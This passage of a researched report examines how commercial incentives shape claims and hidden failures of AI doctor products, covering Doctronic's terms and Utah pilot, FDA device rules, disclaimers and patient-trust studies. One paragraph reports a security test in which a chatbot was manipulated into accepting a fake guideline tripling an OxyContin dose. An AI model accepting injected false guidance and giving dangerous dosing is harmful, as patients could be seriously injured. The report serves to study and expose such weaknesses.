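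If investors valued a smaller company in the same way, $3,000 of extra annual revenue, or 77 visits at Doctronic's prices, would add $150,000 to its value on paper. Few companies get such a high valuation, and it can vanish quickly, as Babylon's did. But founders who expect one have a strong reason to attract users before they know how well the product works.

Investors also see growth long before they see health outcomes. When Doctronic bought a children's telehealth service in July, Pennic reported that it had supported over 30 million health encounters in two years. That number shows demand, but the company could have reached it with either excellent or mediocre advice.

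### The dental AI pitch

Dental AI companies sell software that marks possible decay and other problems on X-rays. *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Moezzi and Hofmann, 2026) studied how four of them advertised to dentists in September and October 2025. The companies promoted better detection but also higher income.

Overjet advertised an "18× average ROI" (return on investment) and "25% higher care acceptance", meaning that more patients agree to the treatment their dentist recommends. Pearl claimed that acceptance rose 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings, and wrote that its images make it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. VideaHealth offered to "unlock hidden revenue" in X-rays the clinic already had. Diagnocat emphasized saving time more.

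These numbers are as hard to interpret as an AI doctor's accuracy figure. If 60 of every 100 patients used to accept treatment, "25% higher" could mean 75 (a relative increase) or 85 (an increase in percentage points). If "18×" means $18 of extra revenue for every dollar spent, a clinic paying $5,000 a year would bill an extra $90,000, and patients or their insurers would pay it.

Some of that extra treatment may be good for patients. People often put off dental work they need, and a clear picture may help them understand why they need it. But a rise in acceptance doesn't show which crowns were necessary. None of the four companies mentioned the risk of overtreatment in the material Moezzi and Hofmann examined.

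Moezzi and Hofmann show that some sellers openly promote diagnostic AI as a way to sell more treatment. They can't say how common this marketing is, because they chose well-known companies and looked for material about topics such as revenue and patient acceptance. They also didn't measure whether dentists who bought the software treated patients unnecessarily.

### Do incentives change the claims?

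The best evidence that funding affects results comes from other medical products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and devices. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results than studies with other sponsors, and 34% more likely to draw favorable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

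There is little direct evidence on whether company funding biases studies of AI doctors. Companies paid for several of the favorable studies described earlier, including K Health's comparison with doctors and the test of symptom checkers in which Ada's app came first. But a company with a good product also has more reason to pay for a study, so a favorable result doesn't prove bias. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare company-funded and independent tests of the same product on the same task.

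In the audit by Day and colleagues, the number of clinical claims startups made had almost no relation to their evidence. This could happen if companies wrote their claims to attract customers, but also if they sincerely overestimated weak evidence or if the registers missed much of the real evidence.

After Business Insider asked Gallagher about the fake doctors, the number of active advertisements mentioning MEDVi fell from over 5,000 to roughly 2,800. This suggests that sellers can change their claims quickly when making them becomes riskier, although one company's response to a scandal can't show how sellers behave in general.

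### What keeps sellers honest

Professional buyers are harder to mislead than patients because they can test a product before they rely on it. Mount Sinai has added a link to OpenEvidence to its patient records, but won't give the company access to patient data without rigorous testing. Even so, a third of its 9,000 doctors were already using the chatbot regularly when the hospital's executives found out, the Miami Herald reports. Investors quoted by MedCity News praise reaching doctors directly because it avoids slow hospital purchasing, but part of that delay is the checking that patients can't do.

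*OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenEvidence began letting all US hospitals build its product into their record systems for free. Hospitals can't threaten to stop paying for a free product, but they can still refuse to install it.

Insurers and employers can check some claims with their own billing data. If Doctronic promises an employer fewer emergency visits, the employer's insurer can count the visits. The insurer also has to check what happened to patients afterwards, because an AI that wrongly told people to stay at home would reduce emergency visits too.

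A lawsuit can cost much more than $150,000, so liability may matter more than regulators' penalties. But patients have to discover that the advice was wrong and prove that it harmed them. Investors may find it easier to show what they lost. Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold unreliable blood tests, went to prison for defrauding investors, but the jury acquitted her of defrauding patients.

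Concern for reputation discourages overclaiming most at companies that have a lot to lose. OpenAI sells many other products to people who use ChatGPT for health, so a medical scandal could cost it far more than its health business earns. A new company with one product has less to lose and can close or change its name. Rivals can also expose exaggerated claims, as Ada's study exposed Babylon's, but they have less reason to if their own claims are just as weak.

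### Sellers who believe their claims

People can overclaim without lying. AI has beaten doctors on many tests, and a founder who has seen those results may sincerely believe that the product will also outperform doctors with real patients. Feng's audit of AI papers found that academic researchers often overclaim in a similar way with nothing to sell, although they do have careers to advance.

Doctronic shows some awareness that its advertising differs from its legal position. On its pricing page it offers "comprehensive medical advice", but in its homepage disclaimer it denies giving any. However, a lawyer may have written the disclaimer and someone else the advertisement, so the contradiction doesn't prove that anyone at the company disbelieves its claims.

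Incentives can favor exaggerated claims even when every seller is sincere. Suppose ten companies have apps that each diagnose 80% of cases correctly, and each company tests its app on 50 cases and honestly advertises the result. By luck alone, the highest of the ten results will average about 88%. Customers and investors who choose the company with the highest result will usually choose one that unknowingly overstates its app's accuracy. That company could discover the error by testing its app on 50 new cases, where it would average 80%, but it would risk losing its best advertisement.

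## How do commercial incentives keep failures out of sight?

Most of what is documented about AI doctors looks more like neglect than concealment. A company has to know about a failure to conceal it, and when it skips the second test, nobody has found one. Nobody earns money by looking for bad outcomes, and a seller's contracts, legal category and choice of tests can make them harder for anyone else to find.

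### Advertised as a doctor

Doctronic calls its product an AI doctor, and the company's *Medical Disclaimer* lists "preliminary assessments and treatment recommendations" among the product's possible uses. But under the company's *Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, the AI "is not a physician", gives no medical advice and exists only to help people communicate with a physician. Users agree to review its answers promptly with a clinician and not to base significant health decisions on them alone.

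The terms also forbid people to use the AI for chest pain, difficulty breathing, a suspected stroke, or "acute or rapidly worsening symptoms that may indicate a life-threatening condition". People with these symptoms do need emergency care. But someone with an unfamiliar pain often asks the AI because they don't know whether it is dangerous, so they would have to do their own triage before they could follow the rule.

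Doctronic was blunter in an earlier version, its *Terms of Service* (2024), which called the product "frequently incorrect" and "often wrong". The company barred anyone who had no primary care physician or whose physician had not given express permission. Doctronic gave no number with "frequently incorrect", so the phrase may have been a lawyer's precaution rather than a measured error rate. Either way, the company disclosed that its AI made mistakes, but in a document that few people read.

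This double message lets Doctronic present bad advice as misuse. If a person stays at home because of what the AI wrote and becomes seriously ill, Doctronic can answer that the person agreed to check with a doctor. But the contradiction doesn't show that Doctronic knew of any particular failure and hid it.

### Liability in Utah

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, March 2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and of law at Stanford, examines Doctronic's prescription pilot. Mello explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. She takes the pilot's aims seriously because many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor to renew a prescription.

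Mello was concerned about who would pay if the AI made a mistake. The contract required Doctronic to cover any liability costs for the state, and the company had bought special malpractice insurance. But according to a passage quoted by Telecare Aware, patients had to accept terms in which Doctronic disclaimed all responsibility for errors and harm. Those terms were apparently written for the AI doctor. Patients, unlike the state, therefore had no clear promise of compensation.

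The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), as signed, leaves anyone harmed by the AI free to seek any remedy the law allows. Doctronic has since rewritten its own terms, and the new ones treat the two services very differently.

| | AI chat, 2024 terms | AI chat, current terms | Utah renewals, current terms |
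|---|---|---|---|
| Legal description | "Not a doctor" | "Not a physician" | The practice of medicine by a named physician |
| Most that Doctronic agrees to pay | $1 or three months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The limits of its insurance |

The new terms address much of Mello's criticism of the renewal service. But the chat is free, so a person who used only the chat can claim at most $200, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Doctronic also disclaims all liability for the chat's output, so it might contest even that amount. Courts may not enforce all of these limits, and under the terms they don't apply to liability that a company can't legally limit.

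Users also agree to settle most disputes by individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. They can still go to a small claims court or ask a court to stop a harmful practice, but they can't join a class action. A thousand people with $200 claims could together seek $200,000, enough to interest a law firm, but each of them alone probably couldn't find a lawyer. Arbitration hearings are usually private, so other patients may never hear about a mistake.

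Users can opt out by sending a written notice to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. Someone who learns a year later that the AI missed a cancer can no longer opt out.

These clauses are known to exist, but their effect has not been documented. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (Marketplace, 2026), Mello says that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI is responsible for its errors, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The lack of lawsuits could mean that few people have been harmed, or that the people harmed never found out or couldn't afford to sue.

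### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA must review many devices before companies can sell them, although it exempts many low-risk ones. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database. If a chatbot isn't a device, its maker doesn't have to get FDA review or report such harms.

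OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." If the FDA accepts this as an accurate account of the product's purpose, OpenAI doesn't have to submit the product for review or report harm from it.

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA should not accept OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis. They point out that a product with several functions can fall under the FDA's authority because of just one of them. The agency can also look beyond a company's statements to the product's design, its distribution, and what the company knows about how customers use it. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of a doctor. If OpenAI doesn't prevent this, Martin and Peile argue, diagnosis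 is part of the product's design, even if the announcement says otherwise.

One argument against them is that people also diagnose themselves with search engines and encyclopedias, which would be medical devices too if predictable use were enough. Under the FDA's rule on intended use, an authorized device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that clinicians use it in another way. That rule doesn't cover patients using an unreviewed chatbot, but the same reasoning could apply. Strict guardrails would also have a drawback, because a chatbot that refused every question about symptoms couldn't tell a person with a stroke to call an ambulance.

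OpenAI's own tests may be better evidence of how it intends its models to be used than its customers' behavior is. HealthBench scores models on referring users to care, so the company evidently expects them to do some triage. But if regulators used safety tests as proof that a product is a medical device, companies would have a reason to stop running the tests or publishing the results.

Congress has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, or if it supports decisions by health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA made its guidance on both wellness products and decision-support software more permissive. Neither exclusion fits a chatbot that tells a patient what is probably causing their chest pain, because the patient is not a health professional and the question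 is about disease. Whether ChatGPT Health is a device therefore depends on its intended use.

Doctronic would find it harder to rely on a disclaimer than OpenAI would, because it markets its product as providing assessments and treatment recommendations, and marketing is ordinary evidence of intended use. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told a reporter, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The remark suggests that the company gives regulation little attention, not that it is hiding something from regulators.

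### Harm that nobody counts

To calculate how often an AI doctor harms people, a researcher needs the number of consultations and the number that ended badly. Companies sometimes publish the number of consultations, in whatever form they choose. But even they usually don't know how many ended badly, because the conversation is over before the patient's outcome is known.

Doctronic reported more than 14 million chats in its proposal to Utah, which became part of the contract signed in October 2025. Suppose that one chat in 10,000 led to serious harm, and that one harmed person in 100 told the company (both rates are invented). Then 1,400 people would be harmed, and the company would receive 14 reports. Even if the company hid nothing, anyone who divided 14 by 14 million would conclude that the risk was one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

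The Utah contract shows how much more a company can record when a regulator requires it.

| | Prescription renewals in Utah | Free AI chat |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Doctronic verifies it | Anonymous by default |
| Physicians' review | The first 250 patients before the renewal, the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month | Left to the user |
| Reports to the state | Monthly figures, complaints, and any harm Doctronic learns of | None under this contract |

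The renewals are probably the safer of the two services. They cover only drugs a clinician has already prescribed and exclude controlled substances such as opioids. The chat deals with people who have no diagnosis, but the contract's reporting rules don't apply to it.

Even for renewals, Doctronic has to report only the harm it "becomes aware" of, and the contract doesn't require it to contact every patient afterwards. The contract also exempts the AI from a state rule that telehealth providers must keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision, so evidence of a mistake may exist, but patients can't use that rule to get it.

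Anonymity has benefits, since people may ask about an embarrassing or stigmatized condition only if nobody knows who they are. A company could still ask willing users a week later whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. People who were badly harmed might not answer, but incomplete replies would be better than none. The company would have to pay for this work, and would most likely get a list of its own mistakes. Outside the FDA's system for devices, the US has no national register to which chatbot companies must report harm.

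### Who chooses the test?

Doctronic's Utah application used a good result for one product in place of missing evidence about another. The study of 500 visits it cited tested the AI doctor on the company's website, not the renewal service. According to Telecare Aware's account of Mello's article, the company had tested the renewal system only in simulations.

The company also proposed measures of the pilot's performance, starting with what share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The proposal adds patient satisfaction and speed later, but it doesn't define a failing score. The approval rate is a particularly poor measure of safety, because an AI that renewed everything would score 100%.

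Agreement with physicians is more informative, but the physicians work for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first published results came from these physicians' reviews. The proposal does include an annual review of "clinical outcomes", which could capture what the other measures miss.

Doctronic's terms restrict outsiders who want to run their own tests. Without written permission, users may not enter false information or use automated software. A study like Mount Sinai's, in which researchers describe invented patients, would break the rule against false information. Users also may not put the AI's answers into another company's AI, so they can't grade the answers with an outside LLM, which is how Doctronic's own study produced the 99.2%.

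These rules have legitimate purposes, such as stopping competitors from copying a product, and they have not prevented all outside testing. In February 2026, the British security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's website chatbot to accept a bogus guideline that tripled the normal dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Telecare Aware. The test showed that a determined person could manipulate the chatbot. It did not show that ordinary patients received such advice, and the renewal service can't prescribe opioids.

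Utah asks for more access than the terms allow the public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to give the state a demonstration version that officials can try to break. If the product uses generative AI, applicants must also hand over the test cases from their own attempts to break it. Other sellers could offer independent researchers the same access, but a seller that already has a favorable study of its own has little to gain from independent testing.

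### Old results and new models

Independent tests often describe models that companies have since replaced, as with the Oxford trial and Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health.

A company can dismiss an unfavorable study as outdated, often correctly, and still advertise a favorable one of the same age. Doctronic was still advertising its match rate 17 months after measuring it. Publishing rules don't prevent this, because the company decides when its own evidence is too old.

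Companies can also change a product after a regulator or hospital has examined it. In a passage quoted by Telecare Aware, Mello warns that companies may be able to make substantial changes with less scrutiny than the original version received. Utah's checks are closest at the start, so a mistake introduced by a later update would get the least scrutiny.

Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and an update makes it approve one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, or two a month (these numbers are also invented). If physicians check a random 5% of renewals, they have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of seeing at least one of the two dangerous ones in the first month. After a year and 24 dangerous renewals, the chance rises to about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). If they check 10%, the chance is about 19% after a month and 92% after a year. Doctronic also plans automated checks and lets pharmacists refer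 any renewal to a physician, so it might find the problem sooner.

Companies have good reasons to update their models, including to fix mistakes researchers have found, but they could make independent testing easier by keeping old versions available. Some already label versions by date for software developers, which lets a second team test the same model as the first. However, the apps patients use often change without such a label.

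### The disappearing disclaimers

Chatbots used to say more often that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They submitted each item to each suitable model three times between February and April 2025.

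An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement of the model's limits, such as not being qualified to give medical advice. For medical questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. Across all years, only 4.8% of answers about emergencies had a disclaimer.

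The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the decline could come from the addition of other companies to later samples. But the rate also fell within companies. OpenAI's fell from 26.3% to zero with GPT-4.5, and Google's fell from 57.2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The result for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, so the decline was probably smaller than reported.

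Their definition also excluded advice to see a doctor, which may protect a patient better than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave each of four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 881 (97%) recommended consulting a professional, and more urgent cases got stronger recommendations.

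That is reassuring, although an LLM did most of the rating and its agreement with doctors was only moderate for some models. Nearly every answer also included a referral to a doctor. Human raters had judged 77 of the questions, which received 308 answers, suitable for self-care at first. Only 27 answers in the study lacked a referral, so at least 281 of those 308 (91%) included one. A reader who always sees "consult a doctor" may stop noticing it, even if the wording changes for emergencies.

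Disclaimers can also reappear when the task changes. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues had found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. The two results don't contradict each other, because the hip study asked different questions and also counted reminders that AI should not replace expert evaluation.

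Disclaimers within AI answers to medical questions had become much rarer by early 2025, but the evidence doesn't show why. A company might remove them because they annoy customers or because its models have improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read the images more accurately included fewer disclaimers, which fits either explanation. They write that they couldn't determine the cause because companies don't publish how these features work. They also tested the models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any warning that an app displays beside the chat.

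### When companies disclose, and what remains hidden

Some information about failures does become public. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that in March 2026 there were no plans to evaluate the Utah pilot independently or to publish Doctronic's findings. The first results were public by May, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since started its own review.

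The state also published a summary of cases where the AI and physicians disagreed, and acknowledged that an outside test had found vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives "significant public attention" as a reason for the update. Publicity can therefore make disclosure more likely, at least when a public agency already holds the data.

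OpenAI's HealthBench results and Doctronic's detailed preprint are also voluntary disclosures. Both companies chose what to release, but they released more than a company trying to hide every flaw would have.

None of this rules out deliberate concealment at other companies. Proof usually comes from internal emails, test results or former employees. Courts can force a company to hand over emails and test results during a lawsuit, but arbitration generally gives the person bringing the case less access to them, and few people will start either kind of case over $200. The terms that limit what a company pays for bad advice therefore also make it less likely that anyone will find out what the company knew.

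## How does the marketing change what patients believe and do?

An overclaim harms a patient only if the patient sees it, believes it and relies on the product's advice because of it, and the advice then leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Researchers have studied some of these steps much more closely than others. Even a complete record of a company's emails about its product wouldn't show whether an exaggerated claim changed what any patient did.

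| Step | Best available evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the claim | Audits of what sellers publish | Weak, because audits don't record who reads it |
| Believing it | Randomized experiments with invented products | Fairly strong for accuracy claims, mixed for titles and disclaimers |
| Relying on the advice | Surveys of what users say they did | Moderate for reliance, weak for marketing's part in it |
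| Being helped or harmed | Users' own reports, one published case and the allegations in lawsuits | Weak |

None of the studies below links an AI doctor's marketing claims to patients' later health. The argument that marketing harms patients depends on combining findings from separate studies of different people and products.

### Who sees the claims?

A person who hears about an AI doctor from a friend and opens the chat directly may never see the accuracy figure on its homepage. Most chatbot users in Rock Health's survey had turned to ChatGPT before OpenAI had a health product to advertise. News coverage and general advertising may still have shaped their expectations, but nobody measured that.

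Marketing pages also change or disappear. *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* (Turner, 2026) discusses this problem among businesses that sell unproven stem cell treatments, and recommends that researchers save copies of the pages with more than one archiving tool. Without a copy, a researcher who learns years later that a patient was injured after using a stem cell treatment or an AI doctor may be unable to establish what the company was promising when the patient chose it.

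### Do people believe advice from an AI?

People often trust AI medical advice when they don't know that an AI wrote it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from the online platform HealthTap. They had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer the same questions, and four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers. The team then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public. Every participant read ten questions with answers, drawn at random from 30 doctors' replies, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 less accurate ones.

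In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time but rated their confidence at around 3.9 out of 5. In the second, participants rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Participants' rating | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
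| Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on the first three measures, and the less accurate ones scored about the same as the doctors'. Differences in willingness to follow the advice could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI more readily than a doctor, but it suggests they would follow a less accurate AI answer about as readily as a doctor's.

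An answer counted as "less accurate" even if three physicians rated it "maybe" accurate and the fourth rated it accurate, so the abstract's description of the advice as "potentially harmful" is too strong for some of it. The doctors' replies were also a low standard for comparison. They were short forum posts, at least one of them full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's answers, so part of the AI's advantage may have been clearer writing.

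Telling people that an AI wrote the advice has the opposite effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same four medical conversations, on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. They told some participants that the advice came from a physician, some that it came from an AI, and some that it came from both. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all of it and a physician had edited it.

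Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI was involved. In the second of the two experiments, with 1,230 people, they were also less willing to follow it. That gap was at least 0.31 standard deviations, which is small. At 0.31, a random person from the "human" group would be more willing to follow the advice than a random person from the "AI" group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

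Other experiments also suggest that an AI label lowers trust. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), information had an average trust score of 3.80 when labeled as coming from human professionals and 3.67 when labeled as AI. The label may also affect human doctors. The 1,276 adults in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* were less willing to book an appointment with a physician who used AI. Their average ratings were between 3.15 and 3.32, compared with 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned.

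These findings are compatible with those of Shekar and colleagues, because people can prefer an AI's writing and still rate it lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. A company that sells an AI doctor therefore starts at a disadvantage, which it could try to overcome with a title, an accuracy figure or a badge.

### Professional titles

Giving an AI product a professional title may have little effect on its own. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to be told that health advice came from a licensed human nurse, from ChatGPT or from an "AI nurse". They described the AI nurse as a custom-trained system that used medical data to simulate a health professional, and ChatGPT as a general tool not built for clinical use.

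Participants rated the credibility of advice about diet and chest discomfort from 1 to 5. The human nurse averaged 3.53, ChatGPT 3.21 and the AI nurse 3.13. The difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance, so neither the title "nurse" nor the claim of medical training, which Doctronic also makes about its AI, gave the AI nurse a detectable advantage over ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is famous, so a title might still help one unknown app against another.

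The title did seem to appeal to people who were skeptical of medicine, such as those who believed they understood their health better than most doctors. They tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was 0.18, so skepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings, and the analysis was exploratory. The finding is still worth following up because earlier research links this skepticism to delaying or avoiding doctor visits. If it holds, a professional title would be most persuasive to people who are less likely to check the advice with a human.

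The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort than for diet. An AI that usually tells people what they expect to hear would probably seem more credible than one that corrects them, whatever its title.

A chatbot can also sound like a doctor without being called one. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared conversations with two chatbots. One participant thought one of them "sounds more like a doctor" because it prescribed something with "a big medicine name". Participants often saw advice to rest as a failure to help, and some saw no value in a consultation without a prescription.

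In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The label had no significant effect on trust in the less accurate answers. This is weak evidence for the reassuring conclusion that the label raises trust only in accurate answers. Only 100 people took part, divided among three labels, and a significant effect for one set of answers but not the other doesn't prove that the effects differ.

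### Accuracy figures and badges

Claims about performance had much larger effects. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly varied features and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a visit.

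| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI "better than a specialist" | AI "worse than a general practitioner" | +32.5 |
| AI "about the same as a specialist" | AI "worse than a general practitioner" | +24.8 |
| AI "about the same as a general practitioner" | AI "worse than a general practitioner" | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
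| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

The 32.5-point figure exaggerates what a seller could gain, because it is measured against a claim that the AI is worse than a general practitioner, which no company would advertise. Changing the claim from "about the same as a general practitioner" to "better than a specialist" still adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1). A company that removed the clinician from the visit would lose 18.4 points, but could recover nearly three-quarters of that loss by making the stronger claim. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which the experiment did not test for particular combinations.

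Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) studied how 340 US patients judged a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat (*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*). Each of four things made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app and 13% to 18% more likely to accept it: high accuracy, regulatory approval, a health professional's oversight, and a statement of how the AI improved on usual care. Information about data privacy and how the company managed safety risks mattered less.

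Neither experiment included a badge reading "clinically tested". The nearest equivalents were FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification, both of which a seller has to earn. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, 67% of 982 US adults said that FDA approval of an AI tool was important to them. This gives sellers a reason to obtain approval, but also a reason to imply approval they don't have, or to keep quiet about lacking it, as the sellers of 39 of the 41 skin apps in one audit did.

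Real advertisements probably have smaller effects than these experiments found. Participants had no reason to doubt the descriptions, whereas people often discount a company's praise of its own product. Participants were also choosing between imaginary visits, so their choices had no consequences for them. Still, both experiments show that people respond to a performance claim without seeing the evidence for it, which gives companies a reason to publish unsupported figures.

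### Disclaimers

If marketing makes patients trust a chatbot too much, a disclaimer may not correct that. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 written chatbot conversations, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Some conversations had a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot could not diagnose, but disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether participants said they would seek a second opinion.

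This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail. The conversations differed from one another in several ways, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the effect of the disclaimer is hard to isolate. The researchers also decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check. Participants noticed many of the errors, and on a seven-point scale they trusted the inaccurate advice roughly two points less. But 11% to 36% of them thought each inaccurate answer was accurate, including 27% for the one about chest pain.

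The way a company presents a chatbot may affect reliance more than a one-sentence warning does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several presentations of a chatbot on community health workers in India. With a version called "Health-Dept-Bot", the workers accepted 90.5% of its correct answers but only 9.1% of its wrong ones. With at least one other version, they accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The official presentation seems to have worked by slowing the workers down, while a friendlier version encouraged them to agree quickly on easy questions. Patients have less knowledge than health workers to help them spot a wrong answer.

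### What users say they did

Surveys show that some people rely on a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% had skipped a visit because of its advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*), but 84% still saw a provider (West Health, *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*, 2026).

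Both publications estimate that 14 million Americans skipped a visit, which seems too high. West Health estimates that just over 66 million have ever used AI for health. Even if all of them had used it in those 30 days, the 14% who skipped a visit would be about 9 million people.

In a May 2026 survey by eHealth, an online insurance marketplace, 37% of users said AI advice had led them not to get care, a much higher rate than West Health and Gallup found. Another 30% said it had led them to get care, and 27% said it had changed nothing (EMARKETER, *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care*, 2026). The two surveys are not directly comparable, because West Health and Gallup asked about a single month and about visits that people would otherwise have made.

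EMARKETER suggests that the 37% may reflect false reassurance. It may also reflect good advice, because many minor illnesses don't need a doctor. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Respondents couldn't know what would have happened if they had acted differently, so these figures don't show whether the skipped visits did more harm than the early warnings did good.

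AI advice on mental health may deserve more attention. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health advice later saw a health professional, compared with 58% of those who had used it for physical health advice. Some of the people who didn't see one may have felt better, and some may have had no professional to see.

The KFF poll also has the question closest to a claim that sellers make. Eighteen percent of users said a major reason for using AI was that they felt its information was as reliable as a health professional's, and 65% gave this as at least a minor reason. By comparison, 65% said speed was a major reason. Advertisements that compare an AI to a doctor promote the belief that it is as reliable, but the pollsters didn't ask where users got this belief, and it could also come from good experiences with the product.

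People may act on AI health advice without fully trusting it. Only 4% of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and 34% distrusted it, yet 14% skipped a medical visit. A person who can't afford a doctor might follow advice they doubt, so marketing that changed their trust might not change what they did.

All of these polls rely on what people remember and choose to report, and none checked the answers against medical records. The few observations of actual behavior come from experiments. Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. The platform was fictitious, but participants didn't know that. The link was saved by 18.5% of those who believed the advice came from an AI and 19.3% of those who believed it came from a doctor. The AI label lowered participants' stated willingness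 to follow the advice but did not detectably reduce their interest in the tool. In the Oxford trial, researchers could see what people typed and decided, but the symptoms were imaginary.

Researchers would need people's conversations and their later medical records to see how people actually rely on AI medical advice. Companies hold the conversations and, as DeVerna and colleagues point out, give researchers no way to collect them. Volunteers could share both, but they may be more careful than other people.

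### Lawsuits and case reports

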